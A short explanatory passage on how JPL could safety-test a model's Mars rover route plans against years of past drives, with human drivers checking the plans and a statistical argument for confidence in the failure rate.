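JPL could test whether a model plans safe routes without risking a rover, because it has the images and results from years of earlier drives. It could ask the model to plan those drives using only the data available at the time, and have rover drivers check the plans for dangerous waypoints. If about 300 plans in a row were safe, JPL could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is dangerous. Where a plan left the rover's actual route, however, the drivers would have to judge the ground from images, which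 may not reveal soft sand.
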